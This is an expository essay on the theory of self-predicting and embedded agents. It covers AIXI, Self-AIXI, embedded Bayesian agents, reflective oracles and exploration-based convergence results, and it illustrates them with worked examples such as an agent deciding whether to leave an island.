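Scoring an act by its best continuation gets the agent off the island, but it can have bad results when the agent doesn't control what it does later. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its hardware and make it misbehave.

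Suppose that entering such a room is worth 10 if the robot acts as planned and −100 if it misbehaves, which happens on 20% of visits. Entering is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 on average. A robot that assumes it will act as planned values entering at 10, so it enters. After misbehaving, it plans not to repeat the action, but it still assumes it will follow its plan, so it goes back in and keeps losing 12 per visit on average. A robot that predicts its own behaviour from its record would learn that it acts as planned only 80% of the time. That is below the 10/11 needed to break even, so it would stay out.

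Wyeth calls this kind of interference *action corruption*. In one remedy, which he developed with Marcus Hutter, the agent works out at every step what it had meant to do in the past, and treats any difference between its intended and actual behaviour as a fact about the environment. The alternative is to give the agent a *self-model*, the part of its beliefs that predicts its own actions.

### From AIXI to agents with a self-model

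Formal work on such agents starts from AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers every computer program that might be producing its observations. It gives each program a prior probability of about 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the program's shortest description, so each extra bit halves the prior. It updates these probabilities on its observations, then takes the action with the best continuation, looking ahead without limit. AIXI is *dualistic*: it treats the environment as a separate machine and only exchanges messages with it. It plans its own actions but never predicts them, so it behaves like the robot that kept returning to the room.

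*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) introduced Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI with separate beliefs about its environment and its own policy. At each step, it scores each possible act by assuming that it will afterwards behave as it predicts, and it takes the act with the highest score.

This saves a lot of planning, and the researchers expected it to eventually lead to the same behaviour. At first, the agent improves on its predicted behaviour by looking one step ahead. Its self-model then learns to predict those improvements, so looking one more step ahead is like looking two steps ahead, and so on. Programs such as MuZero, which learns to play board games, also train themselves to predict the results of their own planning. In the researchers' experiments, a computable approximation of Self-AIXI outperformed an approximation of AIXI in three environments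 and matched it in two.

Self-AIXI predicts itself, but its beliefs about itself are separate from its beliefs about the world. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues remove this separation. The beliefs of their *embedded Bayesian agents* range over whole *universes*, including the agent's own behaviour. Let h be the history of acts and observations so far, and let ρ be the agent's average over all the universes it considers possible, weighted by their probabilities. This average has two parts:

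- the self-model, ρ(a | h), which gives the probability that the agent's next act will be a;
- the environment model, ρ(e | h, a), which gives the probability that it will then observe e.

If the agent looks one step ahead, the value of an act is

Q(h, a) = Σₑ ρ(e | h, a) · [(1 − γ) · r(e) + γ · V(h, a, e)]

where r(e) is the reward that arrives with e, γ is the discount factor, and the factor 1 − γ keeps values between 0 and 1 when rewards are. V is the value of continuing from a history as the self-model predicts:

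V(h) = Σₐ ρ(a | h) · Q(h, a)

The agent takes the act with the highest Q. On the island, its self-model assigns probability 0.9 to swimming after a jump. Ignoring discounting and rescaling, being in the water is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1. An agent like AIXI would replace the average in the second formula with the highest Q, so it would value being in the water at 10.

Wyeth's *self-reflective AIXI* also has a single set of beliefs about acts and observations together, and looks one step ahead. It can handle some action corruption without a special remedy. If its hardware has a small, equal chance of switching the chosen act to any other, it learns this and still chooses the best act. But if its hardware always swaps two acts, it selects the act it wants and gets the other one. The agent that reconstructs its intentions would learn to select the other act to get the one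 it wants.

| Agent | What it has beliefs about | How it scores its later choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIXI | Environments | By the best continuation |
| Self-AIXI | Environments and, separately, its own policy | By the continuation it expects |
| Self-reflective AIXI | Acts and observations together | By the continuation it expects |
| Embedded Bayesian agents | Universes that contain the agent | By the best continuation for a set number of steps, then by the one it expects |

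The number of steps in the last row can be one, as in the formula for Q, or unlimited, in which case the agent never uses its self-model to plan.

### When an act is evidence about other agents

An agent with beliefs about whole universes can treat its own acts as evidence about the rest of the world, as evidential decision theory recommends. Meulemans and colleagues illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma in which the agent's opponent may be a copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer gets 3 and the other gets 0.

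Suppose the agent assigns probability c to the other player being an exact copy, and thinks that a player who isn't a copy cooperates with probability p, whatever the agent does. Assume the agent's choice is no evidence about whether the other player is a copy. Cooperating is then worth 2c + 2p(1 − c), and betraying is worth c + (2p + 1)(1 − c). Cooperating is worth 2c − 1 more than betraying, so the agent should cooperate if it is more than 50% sure that it is playing a copy. Self-AIXI could also learn that its opponent tends to match its moves, but it would have to treat the matching as an effect of those moves.

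A prior that favours short programs makes copies more likely. Describing two unrelated agents of 1,000 bits each takes about 2,000 bits, but describing one such agent and specifying two copies takes little more than 1,000. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under any such prior, beliefs about the agent and beliefs about its environment are never fully independent.

### What reflective oracles supply

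An agent can learn to predict itself only if it starts out giving some probability to the truth about itself. Game theorists call this having a *grain of truth*. This condition is hard to meet because these agents are usually more complicated than anything they can consider. For example, AIXI considers only environments that a program can simulate in a certain sense, and no program can simulate AIXI in that sense, so it can't represent a world that contains another AIXI.

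Adding the missing agent to the list of hypotheses doesn't solve the problem. Suppose two agents are learning to predict each other, and the first adds the second's policy to its list. This changes the first agent's beliefs and so may change its own policy, which the second agent must then add to its list. That may change the second agent's policy, which would make the first agent's list out of date again.

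A *reflective oracle* breaks this loop. It is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than p?" The program may consult the same oracle. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, as it did for the machine that always contradicted its answer. Benja Fallenstein and colleagues proved in 2015 that such oracles exist as mathematical objects.

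If an agent and its hypotheses all use the same reflective oracle, the agent can be one of its own hypotheses. It can also predict other agents that use that oracle, including what they predict about the agent itself, and all these predictions are consistent. Meulemans and colleagues also construct a different oracle, which answers questions about the predictions of a universal learner that itself uses the oracle. This second oracle stays closer to the original way of weighting programs, but an agent can consult it only a limited number of times per action, so the agent cannot plan without limit.

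With a reflective oracle, it matters less whether an agent's beliefs about itself are separate from its other beliefs. Wyeth argues that separate and combined beliefs then each give every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability the other gives it, so enough evidence can overcome the difference. The difference can still matter in a one-off game against a copy of the agent, where it has no time to learn.

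The agents also avoid the division by zero in the five-and-ten problem, because they consider some universes in which they act at random and so never give any act probability 0. But Wyeth notes that an agent that read its own source code might give some acts a probability very close to 0, and considers it an open question what would happen then.

### Good predictions without good choices

If an agent has a grain of truth, its predictions about both itself and its environment converge quickly to the truth. For example, if the agent gives the true universe a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, its expected total prediction error over its whole life is at most 1,000 bits.

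However, this guarantee covers only what actually happens. The agent on the island can become certain, correctly, that it will stay. Its estimate of what it would do in the water remains at 0.9, because it never makes that choice. Meulemans and colleagues show that for any deterministic way of behaving, there are beliefs that make that behavior look best and that the agent's experience will never contradict. For example, the agent may believe, like the tribe with its dawn ritual, that any departure from its routine would be catastrophic.

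Catt and colleagues proved that, under two assumptions, Self-AIXI comes to perform as well as AIXI by AIXI's own estimate of value. The first is that the agent's own policy is among the policies it considers, which a reflective oracle can ensure. The second, which they call being *sensible off-policy*, limits how much the agent may underestimate itself after acts it doesn't take.

The second condition concerns the agent's *gap*, which is the value of the best continuation minus the value of the predicted one. From some time on, the largest expected gap that any act would produce must be no more than 1 + α times the expected gap after the agent's own acts, where 1 + α is less than 1/γ. If γ is 0.9, the larger gap can be at most about 11% bigger. On the island, the gap after jumping is 10 − (−1) = 11. If the agent gets only one chance to jump, the gap after staying is 0, so the condition fails.

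Wyeth objects that the condition practically assumes the conclusion, since it amounts to knowing that one would swim without ever having jumped in. Catt and colleagues conjectured that it would hold except in some exotic cases. Meulemans and colleagues proved otherwise by constructing, for any fixed number of planning steps, a computable environment and a prior of the usual kind with which the agent never learns to choose well, even with a grain of truth. Self-AIXI is the case with one step. A grain of truth is therefore not enough to prevent Self-AIXI from failing, though the result doesn't show that it fails with every such prior.

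An agent that looked two steps ahead would leave the island, because it would choose to swim instead of predicting whether it would. It could still fail if the crossing were longer and required more choices. Meulemans and colleagues therefore also consider agents that look further ahead as time passes. They prove that these agents' choices become nearly the best by the agents' own beliefs, without the off-policy condition. But an agent that plans more steps assumes it controls more of its future acts, so this solution brings back the problem of the robot in the radioactive room.

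### Trusting oneself

Perhaps the agent on the island only needs to trust that it will keep choosing well. Wyeth tried to prove that this is enough for self-reflective AIXI in an environment without randomness. According to his theorem, if the agent is confident enough that it is in the true environment and following its own rule for choosing, its behaviour will be close to the best possible. Wyeth has since marked the theorem as broken, because the agent can undervalue acts it doesn't take. He doubts that the theorem is true as stated, but thinks a special kind of oracle that helps agents cooperate might repair it.

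A version of the island example shows what can go wrong. Suppose that following the agent's rule means staying, and that the agent is 99% sure it follows the rule. It gives a 1% chance to being a faulty program that always jumps and then sinks half the time. To score jumping, the agent supposes that it jumps. Since it wouldn't jump if it followed the rule, it must then be the faulty program. Jumping therefore scores 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45, so following the rule does mean staying, as assumed.

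Making the faulty program less likely doesn't help, just as making hardware damage rarer didn't help the agent that feared a cosmic ray. Here, the agent is right to trust that it follows its rule, but it can't infer from this what it would do after breaking the rule.

### Jumping at random

In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) prove, without the off-policy condition, that Self-AIXI learns to choose well if it explores. At each step, it picks a random act with a small probability τ and otherwise takes the act with the highest score. If it has a grain of truth about both its environment and its own policy, its expected future reward eventually stays within a small distance of the best achievable.

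The proof relies on exploration, which gives the agent a chance of at least (τ/|A|)ᵐ of taking any particular sequence of m acts, where |A| is the number of possible acts. The agent's predictions become accurate about what is likely to happen, so they also become accurate about each of these sequences, including those it would never choose deliberately. It then knows the value of each act, given how it will behave afterwards, and nearly always takes the best one. Any remaining shortfall must come from later choices. These are nearly the best for the same reason, and discounting makes very distant ones unimportant.

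It follows that the shortfall is eventually at most 2τ / (1 − γ), on a scale from 0 to 1. If the agent acts at random once in 1,000 steps and γ is 0.9, the bound is 0.02. A guarantee this strong requires some randomness. Tor Lattimore and Hutter had already proved that no deterministic agent, including AIXI, can be guaranteed to get within less than 1/4 of the best value in every environment of a very general kind.

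Suppose the agent on the island gets a new chance to cross each day, and its 0.9 estimate that it will swim if it jumps carries as much weight as nine swims in ten tries. Sooner or later it jumps at random, and once in the water it almost certainly swims. After two crossings, its estimate is 11/12, which is above the 10/11 threshold for jumping, so it starts to jump deliberately.

But an agent that explores in the water will sometimes sink. If it makes one choice per crossing, and one choice in 1,000 is random, it will drown about once in 2,000 crossings. This doesn't violate the guarantee, which compares the agent with the best it could do *from where it is now*. Once it has drowned, no choice would improve its outcome. Catt and colleagues mention an earlier proof that agents meeting similarly strict standards are certain to die. Exploration therefore solves the problem only for an agent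 that can survive its mistakes.

Kim and Lee prove a similar result for a new agent that has no model of its environment. It predicts the total reward that will follow each act, takes the act with the highest prediction, and occasionally acts at random. It also needs a grain of truth, because the rewards it predicts depend on its own later choices.

### Agents that cannot compute everything

No computer could run any of these agents exactly. A program can approximate some reflective oracles by making guesses that eventually settle on the right answers, but it can't determine when it has reached them. The theorems about good choices also apply only in the long run, and don't establish how soon an agent with a limited lifetime would benefit.

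Wyeth no longer expects the theory of AIXI to deal directly with limited computation. An agent with unlimited computing power never has to decide which calculations are worth doing, and it gains nothing from a calculator or from writing things down. Real agents make such decisions and use such aids all the time. They may also fail to predict themselves because working out what they will do can take as long as doing it, a problem that doesn't arise with an oracle.

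A theory of embedded agents with unlimited computing power may not describe any possible agent. An agent inside a world with limited computing power must be limited too, so Wyeth worries about building a "theory of nothing". One could study what happens as computing power grows, but the result might depend on whether the agent's power or the world's grows faster. Wyeth thinks reflective oracles are a reasonable model of agents that reason about equal or weaker agents. But the oracles don't show how an agent should predict something that can outthink it, which could include its own later self after it has learned more or gained more computing power.
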